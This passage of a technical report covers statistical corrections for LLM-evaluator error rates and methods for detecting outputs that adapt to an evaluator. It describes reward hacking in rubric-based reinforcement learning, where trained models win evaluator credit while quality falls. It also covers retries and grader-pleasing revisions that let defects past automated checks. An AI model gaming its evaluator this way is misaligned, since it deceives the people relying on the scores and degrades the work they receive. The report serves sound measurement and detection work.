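|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: better outputs | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| B: more lenient evaluator | 10% | 2.6% | 10% | 10% |
| C: adaptation | 10% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 10% |

Re-scoring the anchor set corrects the estimate when the evaluator is lenient, but it doesn't correct for adaptation, because the evaluator's sensitivity is still 80% on the anchors but only 24% on current outputs.

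### How uncertain the corrected rate is

Error rates measured on a few hundred labels are themselves uncertain, and an honest confidence interval has to include that. Suppose the evaluator has judged n outputs, and people have labelled a defective outputs and b sound ones to measure its error rates. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate, which in terms of defects is

**[r(1 − r)/n + d² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/a + (1 − d)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/b] / J²**

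With 1,000 verdicts, a rejection rate of 6.0%, and 100 labelled outputs of each kind, the estimated defect rate has a standard error of 2.7 percentage points and a 95% interval from zero to about 8%. Treating the evaluator's error rates as exact would understate the standard error as 1.0 points and make the interval too narrow, from 0.7% to 4.6%. Lee and colleagues also add a few imaginary results to each count, which makes the interval more reliable in small samples and here lowers its upper end to 7.3%. In their simulations with 200 labels, such intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals based on the raw verdicts almost never did.

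None of these intervals includes 10%, so all of them would be wrong under leniency or adaptation. They account for the small number of labels but not for the possibility that the labels are out of date.

About 86% of the variance in this example comes from the uncertainty about specificity, because nearly all the outputs are sound. Labelling more sound outputs therefore helps most. Lee and colleagues derive an approximate rule for dividing a fixed number of labels:

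**a / b ≈ r/(1 − r) × √((1 − sensitivity)/(1 − specificity))**

For 200 labels, the rule gives about 25 defective outputs and 175 sound ones, which lowers the standard error from 2.7 points to 2.2. They suggest starting with a pilot of about ten of each to get rough error rates. Outputs have to be labelled before anyone knows which are defective, so the rule is mainly useful to a team that already has a stock of labelled outputs to choose from. A set with only 25 defective outputs would also be poor at detecting a loss of sensitivity, so the team may want a separate set for that.

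Correcting the rejection rate can make it less accurate. Matthias Greiner showed this for disease surveys in 2003, as Fiedler (2026) notes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. At baseline, the raw rejection rate overstates the defect rate by 1.6 points, and its typical error is about 1.9 points when chance is included. The correction removes this bias, but with 100 labels of each kind, the corrected rate has a typical error of 2.7 points.

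### Where the formula breaks down

The correction magnifies every error by 1/J. If the rejection rate is off by one point, the estimated defect rate is off by 1.3 points at baseline, where J is 0.76, and by five points in case C, where J is 0.20. If a team knew that its outputs had adapted and measured the evaluator's new error rates on 100 defective and 100 sound current outputs, its estimate would be about 10%, with a standard error of nearly 10 points. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the evaluator rejects defective and sound outputs at the same rate, so its rejection rate carries no information about defects and the formula divides by zero.

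The formula can also give a negative defect rate. With a specificity of 96%, this happens whenever the rejection rate is below 4%, either by chance or because the evaluator now makes fewer false rejections than the team believes. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested whether items that language models recommended were in a catalogue. For the film dataset MovieLens, one of the judge's two error rates was estimated from three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. The paper kept the raw rates as its main result.

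If specificity is 100%, the formula returns zero for a gate that rejects nothing, like the ordering agent's, however many defects the gate missed. Zhang and colleagues also applied the correction to a hypothetical gate that does reject something. If it caught about one defect in five, a reported defect rate of 10% would mean a true rate of 29–56%. They call this an order-of-magnitude illustration because they had measured the catch rate on recurring problems, whereas the formula needs the rate for individual conversation turns. The difference matters because catching one instance of a recurring problem is much easier than catching every instance.

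### A correction in practice

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon et al., 2026) uses the formula to study how often two reviewers of a scientific paper make the same criticism. There were 65,704 pairs of criticisms to compare, so GPT-5.4 judged whether the two in each pair made the same point about the same part of the reviewed paper. A verdict of "similar" corresponds to a rejection here. On 164 pairs that people had labelled, GPT-5.4 correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs (87.1% sensitivity) and 91 of the 94 dissimilar pairs (96.8% specificity). The corrected rate is therefore (raw rate − 0.032) / 0.840.

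| Who wrote the two criticisms | Raw share similar | Corrected share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two human reviewers | 6.0% | 3.4% | 0–7.7% |
| A human and an AI reviewer | 7.5% | 5.1% | 0.3–9.0% |
| Two different AI models | 20.7% | 20.9% | 16.2–25.4% |

The correction nearly halves the rate for two humans. It barely changes the rate for two AI models, because at around 20% the false matches and missed matches cancel out. In the raw figures, AI reviewers appear to repeat each other about three and a half times as often as humans do, and after the correction about six times as often.

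The figure for humans is fragile because it depends on only three mistakes by GPT-5.4 in 94 dissimilar pairs. With six mistakes, the corrected rate would have been zero. None of the 164 labelled pairs contained two human criticisms, so the correction assumes that the error rates also apply to such pairs. Kim and colleagues call this assumption plausible but untested. A team that applies last year's error rates to a new producer makes the same kind of assumption.

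### Prediction-powered inference

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a different approach in 2023, called prediction-powered inference, or PPI. It takes the evaluator's rejection rate on all outputs and adds its average error on a random sample of current outputs that people have labelled. It needs no separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. If the sample contains m labelled outputs, the estimate is

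**d = r + (missed defects − false rejections) / m**

Suppose a team labels 300 outputs, drawn at random from everything the evaluator judged, including the rejections. Typical results would be:

| Case | Rejection rate | Missed defects in the sample | False rejections in the sample | Estimated defect rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: better outputs | 6.0% | 2 | 12 | 2.7% |
| B: more lenient evaluator | 6.0% | 17 | 5 | 10.0% |
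| C: adaptation | 6.0% | 23 | 11 | 10.0% |

All three estimates are right, apart from rounding. PPI shows whether the producer has improved, but it doesn't identify leniency or adaptation as the cause.

Hiding the verdicts from the labellers is especially important here, because the calculation can't correct for evaluator errors that the labellers miss. The recommender study reports that its labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, which would have biased the labels towards that verdict.

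A team with 300 random labels could also ignore the evaluator and count the defects in the sample. PPI is sometimes worse than that, because a poor evaluator adds noise. A later version, PPI++, solves this by choosing how much weight to give the verdicts:

**d = share of the sample that is defective + λ × (rejection rate overall − rejection rate in the sample)**

If the sample happens to contain more rejections than usual, it probably contains more defects too, so the formula lowers the estimate. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the verdicts. The best λ depends on how closely the verdicts follow the labels. In the worked example, it is about 0.67 at baseline and 0.32 under adaptation.

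Chen and colleagues derive the variance of each method. Their formulas give the following standard errors, in percentage points, for 300 random labels from the period in question and a very large number of verdicts:

| Case | Counting defects in the sample | Rogan–Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| A: better outputs | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| B: more lenient evaluator | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
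| C: adaptation | 1.7 | 6.6 | 1.9 | 1.7 |

Chen and colleagues prove that, with labels like these, PPI is always more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the evaluator is perfect. At baseline, PPI++ improves precision about as much as doubling the number of labels would. Under adaptation, it improves precision only about as much as adding 7% more labels, because the verdicts are such weak evidence of which outputs are defective.

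The advantage can disappear with real evaluators. Chen and colleagues tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, estimating how often people preferred one model's answer to another's. They used 10% of the votes as labels, which gave 41 to 49 labels per comparison. The 90% intervals were 76–96 points wide for Rogan–Gladen, 35–44 for PPI and 27–30 for PPI++. The usual formula gives a width of roughly 23–26 points from the labelled votes alone, so the evaluators' verdicts seem to have added no precision. The evaluators' sensitivity and specificity added up to between 1.14 and 1.46, where 1 is guessing and 2 is perfect.

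Lee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they compared the Rogan–Gladen correction with counting the defects in the same number of random labels. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to exceed about 85% before the correction can be more precise. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

A team that has labelled passed and rejected outputs separately, as recommended in the last section, can weight each group's defect rate by its share of outputs and add the results to get the overall rate. In case B, 6.2% of the 940 passed outputs and 70% of the 60 rejected ones are defective, so the overall rate is 0.94 × 6.2% + 0.06 × 70%, or 10%. This calculation is easier to explain than PPI++, and Chen and colleagues show that it is as precise for a plain random sample once there are enough labels.

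### What old labels can and cannot do

PPI's greater precision depends on having fresh labels. Suppose a team reuses labels from the baseline period, when the evaluator missed 20 defects and made 36 false rejections per 1,000 outputs, an average error of −1.6 points. Applied to the current rejection rate of 6.0%, that error gives an estimated defect rate of 4.4%. This is too high if the outputs have improved, even if the evaluator hasn't changed. When defects are rarer, the evaluator misses fewer of them but makes about as many false rejections, so its average error changes.

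Rogan–Gladen works in this case because it requires only that sensitivity and specificity be the same in the labelled set and the current outputs. Lee and colleagues confirmed the difference in a simulation that fixed the true defect rate of the current outputs at 50% and varied the rate in the labelled set from 25% to 75%. Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased, while PPI was biased whenever the two rates differed. Rogan–Gladen can therefore use an anchor set in which half the outputs are defective, but PPI needs a sample of current outputs with known selection probabilities.

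Whichever formula the team uses, it still can't tell the three cases apart from old labels and the evaluator's old verdicts on the same outputs, because the only new information is the 6.0% rejection rate. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluator's errors may also depend on things like an output's length or style. They suggest measuring the error rates separately for groups such as short and long outputs, then combining the results. This would help with a known change in style, but a team can't create a group for a new kind of defect until it has found that kind of defect.

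### Sharing one calibration between two producers

Measuring an evaluator's error rates once and using them for every producer saves a lot of labelling, but it assumes that the rates are the same for every producer. A team also makes this assumption when it corrects its rejection rates from before and after a new release with the same error rates, since the old and new producers are different systems.

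With shared error rates, the specificity cancels out of the comparison, and the estimated fall in the defect rate is the fall in the rejection rate divided by J. In the worked example, that is 5.6 / 0.76, or 7.4 points. With 100 anchors of each kind, its standard error is only 1.7 points, smaller than for either defect rate alone, so the improvement looks convincing even though the true change is zero under leniency or adaptation.

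The error in the new estimate comes directly from the mismatch in the error rates:

**error = [d × change in sensitivity + (1 − d) × change in false rejection rate] / J**

In case B, the 38-point loss of sensitivity lowers the estimate by 5.0 points. The false rejection rate falls only from 4% to 2%, but this lowers the estimate by another 2.4 points because that rate applies to the 90% of outputs that are sound. In case C, the loss of sensitivity accounts for all 7.4 points.

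Fiedler simulated this problem with two models whose true error rates differed by five percentage points. J was 0.3 for one model and between 0.3 and 0.6 for the other. As the gap in J widened, the shared correction became more biased, and at the widest gap it was further from the truth than the raw verdicts. PPI++ with separate labels for each model stayed fairly accurate throughout. Fiedler also shows why PPI++ has the same problem if the models share labels. For it to remain unbiased when their defect rates differ, λ would have to be 1/J, which makes PPI++ the same as Rogan–Gladen.

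The results were less accurate in a test on real exam questions. Two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and a third, Mistral Large, marked the answers. Gemma's true error rate was 4.8 percentage points lower than Qwen's.

| Method | Estimated error rate of Gemma compared with Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | 12.7 points higher | 7.9 to 17.3 higher |
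| Rogan–Gladen, shared labels | 33.0 points higher | 19.4 to 49.3 higher |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | 0.2 points higher | 52.8 lower to 63.5 higher |
| PPI++, separate labels | 14.9 points lower | 5.9 to 23.7 lower |

The shared correction made a wrong estimate much worse, and its interval clearly excluded the true value. Only PPI++ got the direction of the gap right, but its estimate of the size was about three times too large. An unlucky sample of labelled questions may explain the overestimate, since PPI++ should be right on average when the questions to label are chosen at random.

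The error rates gave a clear warning, since J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. On mathematics questions there was no such warning. The two models were almost equally accurate, and the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance, but the shared correction still put Gemma's error rate 8.9 points above Qwen's, with an interval that excluded zero. The raw verdicts were off by about half as much. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for each model with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between models. For a falling rejection rate, this means labelling outputs from both before and after the fall. A team that has done so can use PPI++ on each period separately, without sharing a correction between them.

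### Setting limits on the error rates

Rogan–Gladen assumes the measured sensitivity and specificity are correct, and PPI doesn't use them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that each error rate lies within certain limits. Its method searches for the combination of defect rate, sensitivity and false rejection rate that makes the observed labels and verdicts most likely, while keeping the error rates within those limits. Without the limits, this search would be about as precise as PPI++ in large samples.

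The limits come from the labelled sample. Suppose a team labels 100 current outputs in case B. Ten are defective, and the evaluator caught 4 of them. The other 90 are sound, and the evaluator rejected 2 of them. Shen and colleagues start by assuming that all values are equally likely, then use a range that has a 75% probability of containing the true value. This method puts sensitivity between 26% and 58% and the false rejection rate between 1.3% and 5.4%. The ranges narrow as the team labels more outputs.

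With a rejection rate of 6.0%, these limits alone would allow any defect rate from about 1% to 19%, so the estimate still depends heavily on the 10 defects in the sample. Because the limits are so loose, the gains are modest. On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, roughly what 10% more labels would achieve. A version that groups outputs by the evaluator's confidence and sets separate limits for each group reduced it by up to about 30%. Both versions helped most when labels were scarce.

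If the limits set on the error rates exclude the true values, the estimate is biased, and more data does not remove the bias. Shen and colleagues show this for the simplest case, in which the user fixes each error rate at a single value. Taking the limits from baseline labels would therefore cause the same problem as taking exact values from them.

Limits can also show how easily a conclusion could be overturned. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) uses them this way for tests that compare language models under two conditions. In one comparison, correcting each condition separately shrank the difference from 11.3 points to 3.2, and with 48 labelled results per condition the interval included zero. More labels would have narrowed the interval but could not have shown that error rates from the labelled audit applied to the results in question. The paper also found that if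 each condition's rate could be wrong by five points in either direction, only one of three comparisons was certain to keep its sign.

A team without current labels can do the same with the Rogan–Gladen formula. Suppose it assumes that the evaluator now catches between 40% and 85% of defects and wrongly rejects between 2% and 4% of sound outputs. A rejection rate of 6.0% then implies a defect rate between 2.5% and 10.5%. If sensitivity could be as low as 24%, as it is under adaptation, the upper end rises to 18%. Both ranges include the original 10%, so the team could not yet claim that its producer had improved.

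## Detecting outputs that have adapted to the evaluator

Outputs can adapt to an evaluator even if nobody intends to fool it. Any process that keeps whatever passes favours better outputs, but it also favours outputs with defects that the evaluator doesn't detect.

In the worked example, hiding a defect lowers the rejection rate slightly more than removing it. Suppose one change to the producer removes ten defects from 1,000 outputs, which lowers rejections by 7.6, as in the first section. Another change turns the ten defects into a kind the evaluator never catches, which lowers rejections by 8. A team that chose by rejection rate alone would choose the second change.

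Training on the evaluator's score is the most direct way that outputs adapt to the evaluator. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each prompt, an evaluator scores them, and the training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Editing the producer's instructions until rejections stop has a similar effect, because the developer keeps the wording that passes without learning why it passes. Retries select among individual outputs, because the producer keeps trying until one passes and only that one counts.

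### Retries and resubmissions

Suppose the evaluator catches a defect 80% of the time, and the producer may submit three attempts. If every attempt has the defect and the evaluator's mistakes are independent, the evaluator rejects all three with probability 0.8³, or 51%. The defect therefore gets through 49% of the time. The table applies this to the worked example, assuming revisions never fix anything.

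| Attempts allowed | Final rejections per 1,000 tasks | Defective outputs that pass | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 116 | 20 | 2.3% |
| 2 | 65 | 36 | 3.9% |
| 3 | 51 | 49 | 5.1% |

A dashboard of final verdicts would show rejections falling by more than half, even though the producer makes as many defects as before and the evaluator judges each attempt just as well.

An evaluator that catches 80% of defects would let 49% through within three attempts if its mistakes were independent, but they are unlikely to be fully independent. If it always catches 60% of defects and has an even chance of catching each of the rest on every attempt, it still catches 80% on average, but only 35% get through within three attempts. If it always gives the same verdict on the same defect, retrying makes no difference and 20% get through. Feedback can push the share above 49%, because the producer may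 remove whatever drew the objection and leave the defect. If the chance of catching a defect fell from 80% to 60% to 40% over the three attempts, the defect would get through 81% of the time.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system with this risk, in which one AI model edits a prompt and another grades the edit and can send it back with reasons. After three failed attempts, the system restores the last version that worked. The editing model has a record of the objections to its earlier drafts, which helps it fix the problems. The paper acknowledges that this record can also lead the model, over repeated attempts, to produce edits that suit the grader instead of the task.

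A policy of allowing retries gives every correctly rejected output another chance to pass, which more than doubles the escape rate in the table. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, argue that a wrongly failed attempt "merely costs a retry", whereas a wrongly passed one puts a broken agent into use. This is reasonable for a single verdict, but assessing a retry policy also requires counting the bad outputs that pass on a later attempt.

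Teams should therefore measure first submissions and resubmissions separately. If the producer resubmitted all 116 rejected outputs unchanged, and the evaluator's mistakes were independent from one attempt to the next, about 16 of the 80 defective outputs and 35 of the 36 sound ones would pass. About a third of the outputs that passed on the second attempt would then be defective, compared with 2.3% of those that passed on the first. Labelling a few dozen successful resubmissions takes little work and can show whether the producer repairs its faults.

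A rise in scores after revision is weak evidence that the outputs improved. *LLM-REVal* (2025) simulated peer review with AI reviewers and revised the rejected papers in response to their comments. The average score rose from 5.79 to 6.09 for 22 papers written by AI and from 5.66 to 6.02 for 35 written by people. But some rejected papers were probably unlucky in the first round, so the averages could have risen without any revision. To separate luck from revision, a team can resubmit some of the original outputs unchanged. To tell whether the revisions improved the outputs, it needs labels or an evaluator that did not supply the feedback.

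### How a score can rise while quality falls

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this pattern systematically in 2022. They used a large "gold" model in place of human judges, who would have cost too much, and trained smaller models to imitate its scores. They then selected outputs that scored well with the smaller models, or trained a model to produce such outputs. The gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

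When they drew n answers and kept the one with the highest score, the change in the gold score followed

**gain = d × (α − β × d)**

The distance d measures how far selection has moved the outputs from what the producer would normally write. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The constant α describes the initial benefit of selection, and β describes how quickly the smaller model's errors erode it. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance. Keeping the best of three answers gives a d of about 0.7, and keeping the best of 1,000 gives about 2.4. A few retries therefore apply only mild selection pressure, but long training can move the outputs much further.

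*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows why a good evaluator can still fail under this pressure. In its model, training multiplies the probability of an answer with score u, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a factor proportional to e^(u/b), where a smaller b means stronger training. When b is 0.1, the factor for an answer scoring 1 is about 150 times the factor for an answer scoring 0.5. Errors among the highest-scoring answers therefore matter far more than errors elsewhere. An evaluator can look accurate on an anchor set of ordinary outputs and still be wrong about the outputs that training makes common.

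In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same rise and fall when an evaluator scored answers against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for each question. They trained the model Qwen3-8B on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini scoring its answers. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger evaluator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded its answers to a separate set of difficult health questions. Both scores rose until about step 240. The stronger evaluator's score then declined from its peak of 31.2%, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger evaluator's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak by step 600.

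The shape of these curves is better evidence than the gap between them. An evaluator that is too generous by a constant amount would give higher scores throughout, but would not make the other evaluator's scores fall. Yang and colleagues admit that the stronger evaluator's own errors might have changed as the answers changed. They also found that late answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which makes it more likely that the answers really did get worse.

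### The share of new credit that outside evaluators reject

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, 2026) presents a way to measure adaptation as it develops. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with rubrics, using GPT-4o-mini as a weak training evaluator and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which played no part in the training, judged the same answers against the same rubrics.

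At intervals of 25 training steps, the researchers tested the model on the same 300 questions in each subject. They looked for criteria that the training evaluator had just begun to mark as met, and calculated the share that the panel rejected:

**exploitation rate = Σ(w × N × J) / Σ(w × N)**

The sums run over every criterion for every question. Each criterion has weight w. N is 1 if the training evaluator credits the criterion now but did not at the previous check, and 0 otherwise. J is 1 if all three panel members judge that the answer does not meet the criterion, and 0 otherwise. If a model gains credit for ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

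| Training evaluator and subject | Initial agreement with the panel's majority | New credit that the panel rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, medical | 82.9% | Rises from 39% to 65% |
| Weak, science | 75.8% | Rises from 63% to 75% |
| Strong, medical | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong, science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak evaluator, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. With the strong evaluator, the two scores stayed close together. Mahmoud and colleagues treat the exploitation rate as a lower bound because a single dissenting panel member keeps a credit from counting as wrong.

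However, the level of the rate is hard to interpret, because a weak evaluator changes some verdicts by chance and its mistaken approvals would show up among the new credits. As real improvements run out, these mistakes make up a larger share of the new credits, so the rate could rise somewhat even without more adaptation. Chance alone would not explain why the training score kept climbing after the panel's score had stopped. A team using this measure should compare it with the rate from running an unchanged producer twice.

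The results also held on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by physicians. The model trained with the weak evaluator peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with the strong evaluator kept improving and finished at 0.316. Repeats of the weak-evaluator medical run with 14- and 32-billion-parameter models gave nearly the same exploitation rates, which started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Each set-up had only one training run.

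### A signal from the producer's own probabilities

The panel is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a signal that needs no outside evaluator. They give the trained model the rubric along with the question and have it write ten answers. They then calculate how probable the model finds each answer with the rubric in view and without it:

**gap = average of (log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with it)**

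The gap is averaged per token, the short unit of text that a model processes. It is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the model learns to write much as it would if it could see the rubric, even when it can't.

In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. The training evaluator's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it could not be used to decide when to stop. Measuring the gap requires access to the producer's probabilities, which a team that buys its model through an online service may not have.

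The gap also can't reveal faults that the rubric doesn't cover. In the strong-evaluator medical run, the gap kept improving until the end, but when the three panel models compared answers without the rubric, they favoured the original model on 78.4% of questions. With the rubric, they favoured the trained model on 85.8%. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

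The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this by changing the balance. The judges may also dislike length more than doctors or patients would, but the answers did contain more false claims as training went on. A stronger evaluator with the same instructions would not solve this, so the outside check should sometimes assess the output's overall quality.

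### Finding when adaptation begins

In most training runs, nobody knows which weakness in the evaluator the model has found or when it found it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) made both observable in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding a weakness themselves. One evaluator gave the ordinary score, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature unrelated to its quality, such as self-praise. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on the combined score and tracked the two parts separately.

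Wang and colleagues tried four features on each of two datasets, one for following instructions and one for health questions. In six of the eight settings, the model began to exploit the bonus, and the ordinary score levelled off or fell while the combined score rose. The other two settings showed no adaptation. The researchers suspect that the feature was too rare in the model's answers for the model to learn to use it in the training time available. A weakness in the evaluator therefore doesn't always lead to adaptation, but adaptation may still appear in a longer run when a short one shows none.

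The researchers dated the onset to the first step at which the bonus had opened a clear gap between the combined and ordinary scores and the feature was common among high-scoring answers. They repeated this with 12 pairs of thresholds and used the step that came up most often. The onsets ranged from step 68 to step 478. Features that were initially about as common in good answers as in poor ones reached onset by about step 120. The two most clearly associated with poor answers took more than 450 steps. Weaknesses that resemble good work may therefore appear first, when they are hardest to distinguish from real progress.

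Runs without the bonus served as a control. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the model scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training on the ordinary score, and between 23.7 and 27.3 after training with a bonus. On the health questions, its score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 without a bonus and ended between 36.1 and 44.4 with one. Two of the three health runs with a bonus still beat the untrained model. Comparing those two only with the untrained model would have shown an improvement and hidden how much adaptation had lowered their scores.

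Wang and colleagues also tested whether an AI agent could find the onset of adaptation from training logs. They gave it the prompts, answers, rubrics and combined scores, but not the separate bonus. The agent compared early answers with late ones, proposed an explanation for the difference and then searched for the step where the change began. The best version found all six onsets, with an average error of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six. A team can copy the basic method by reading old and new passing outputs side by side, since a repeated habit may look harmless in any single output. All six runs contained adaptation, so the test did not measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

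### A case where the gains survived

Training against a rubric doesn't always produce adaptation. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) at the investment company Vanguard trained a model to rewrite search queries. They rewarded it both for finding passages that contained the answer and for meeting a rubric based on experts' judgments. Its queries returned the correct passage among the top three results 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.9% for a model trained on the retrieval reward alone.

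Two outside judges from different model families then scored the final answers without seeing the rubric. Their average score rose from 0.743 to 0.755 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gain is small, but both judges gave higher scores to every version trained with the rubric, across three rubric weights and two search depths.

The design also left little room for adaptation to inflate the outside scores. The trained model wrote only the search query, while a separate, unchanged model wrote the answer that the judges read. The judges also had a correct answer to compare it with, and few evaluators work under conditions this favourable.

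The models trained in these studies are small, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models may find more real improvements, or they may find an evaluator's weaknesses sooner. Mahmoud and colleagues saw little difference between models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, but that result may not hold for the largest current systems.

### Testing with a reference evaluator

To test for adaptation in a working system, a team can have a reference evaluator judge stored outputs from before and after the rejection rate fell. Suppose it catches 90% of familiar defects and wrongly rejects 2% of sound outputs. It would then reject 108 of the 1,000 baseline outputs. If the outputs have improved, it would reject 43 of the new ones. If they have adapted, the result depends on how well it detects the new kind of defect:

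| Share of new defects that the reference evaluator catches | Rejections per 1,000 adapted outputs |
|---|---|
| 90% | 108 |
| 60% | 86 |
| 30% | 63 |
| 5%, about the same as the current evaluator | 44 |

A sample of 300 outputs from each period is usually enough to distinguish the extremes, because the reference evaluator would reject about 32 of the adapted outputs in the first row and 13 of the improved ones. But if the reference evaluator shares the current evaluator's blind spot, adaptation looks almost the same as improvement. A steady number of rejections by the reference evaluator is therefore stronger evidence that outputs have adapted than a falling number is that they have improved.

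The main objection to reference evaluators is that they may share the training evaluator's mistakes and preferences, and there is some evidence for this. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the weak training evaluator made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but that the kinds of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions. Their count includes only mistakes that the panel caught, so it omits any that all the models shared. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on instructions with a bonus for self-praise became worse at following instructions. It still scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, a general test with an AI judge, compared with 8.5 for the model trained without the bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge's preferences matched the adapted style.

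Using a different model may not be enough to avoid a shared blind spot. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) compared three AI judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, and found that what the judges were shown mattered more than which judge was used. The paper also tested a system that revised its answers using a judge's feedback. When the judge was not shown the material that the answers were supposed to follow, the revisions made the system worse at both following instructions and answering questions. Each further round made it even worse at following instructions.

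A reference evaluator should have more information than the current evaluator, such as the source documents, the results of running the code, or a record of what an agent did. Mechanical checks can also help, because a program that tests whether a quotation appears in its source does not have a language model's biases. People still need to label some of the outputs that passed, since every automated check may miss the same new defect.

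The reference evaluator also has to stay out of development. If engineers revise the producer whenever the reference evaluator rejects an output, they start selecting for outputs that pass both evaluators. Running it only occasionally and giving engineers the totals without its comments slows this down. Occasional runs also save money. The stronger evaluator that Yang and colleagues used cost at least 20 times as much per token as the one they trained with.

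### Withheld criteria and the precedent of school tests

A team can also withhold some of its criteria from the producer. The current evaluator still checks the withheld criteria, but they don't affect its verdicts, feedback or any training score. If the outputs have improved in general, they should do better on the withheld criteria too. If failures become less common only on the criteria that the producer's developers optimise for, the improvement is narrower than the rejection rate suggests.

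A withheld criterion that nearly duplicates a visible one can't reveal much, because the same trick satisfies both. If three criteria express the same requirement and the team withholds half of its criteria at random, the chance that it withholds all three is only about one in eight. But a real improvement may not affect withheld criteria that are unrelated to the visible ones. It is probably best to group similar criteria first and withhold whole groups from each broad area of quality.

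Yang and colleagues used a related idea to reduce adaptation. In *Rubric Dropout*, each training step ignores a random 30–50% of the criteria, so the model can't rely on any one of them. With about half ignored, the stronger evaluator's scores over steps 400 to 600 averaged 30.1% on medical questions and 57.4% on science questions, compared with 28.2% and 50.4% without dropout. The science score still fell by 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. The training evaluator's score on familiar medical questions was about 98% either way. Since every criterion is used at some point in training, dropout makes adaptation harder but does not provide a clean test for it.

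Education researchers have long used separate tests for the same purpose. When schools face consequences for their results, teachers may concentrate on what usually appears on the official test. Scores then rise faster than knowledge, which researchers call score inflation. To detect it, they give students an audit test, which covers the same subject but which nobody has prepared them for.

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied a large US school district that had switched from one commercial test to another four years earlier. Its average scores had dropped after the switch and then recovered. When the researchers gave some classes the old test, third-graders' mathematics results were about half a school year below those on the new test. The students had apparently become better at the new test without knowing more mathematics.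 *Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this research, objects that the study did not identify the district or the tests.

Later work compared state tests with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test with little at stake for individual schools. *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* found considerable score inflation in several states with quite different testing systems. But Education Week (2010) describes a Center on Education Policy study in which scores on both tests rose in most states, which suggests that students had learned more. The states that gained most on their own tests were often not those that gained most on NAEP. Inflation could explain this, but so could a closer match between state tests and the local curriculum.

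The same ambiguity affects withheld criteria. A producer may improve more on the visible criteria because its developers have learned what users want, so the direction of change on the withheld criteria is easier to interpret than the size of the gap between the two sets.

An audit can miss adaptation if it is too similar to the original test. *CleanScore* (2026) examines audits that reword benchmark questions to find out whether an AI model has already seen them. A model that does equally well on both versions may still have learned the answers, even if it hasn't memorised the exact wording. Rewording an evaluator's instructions is a similarly weak test, because the evaluator may still rely on the same signs of quality.

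### Keeping a producer that never sees the feedback

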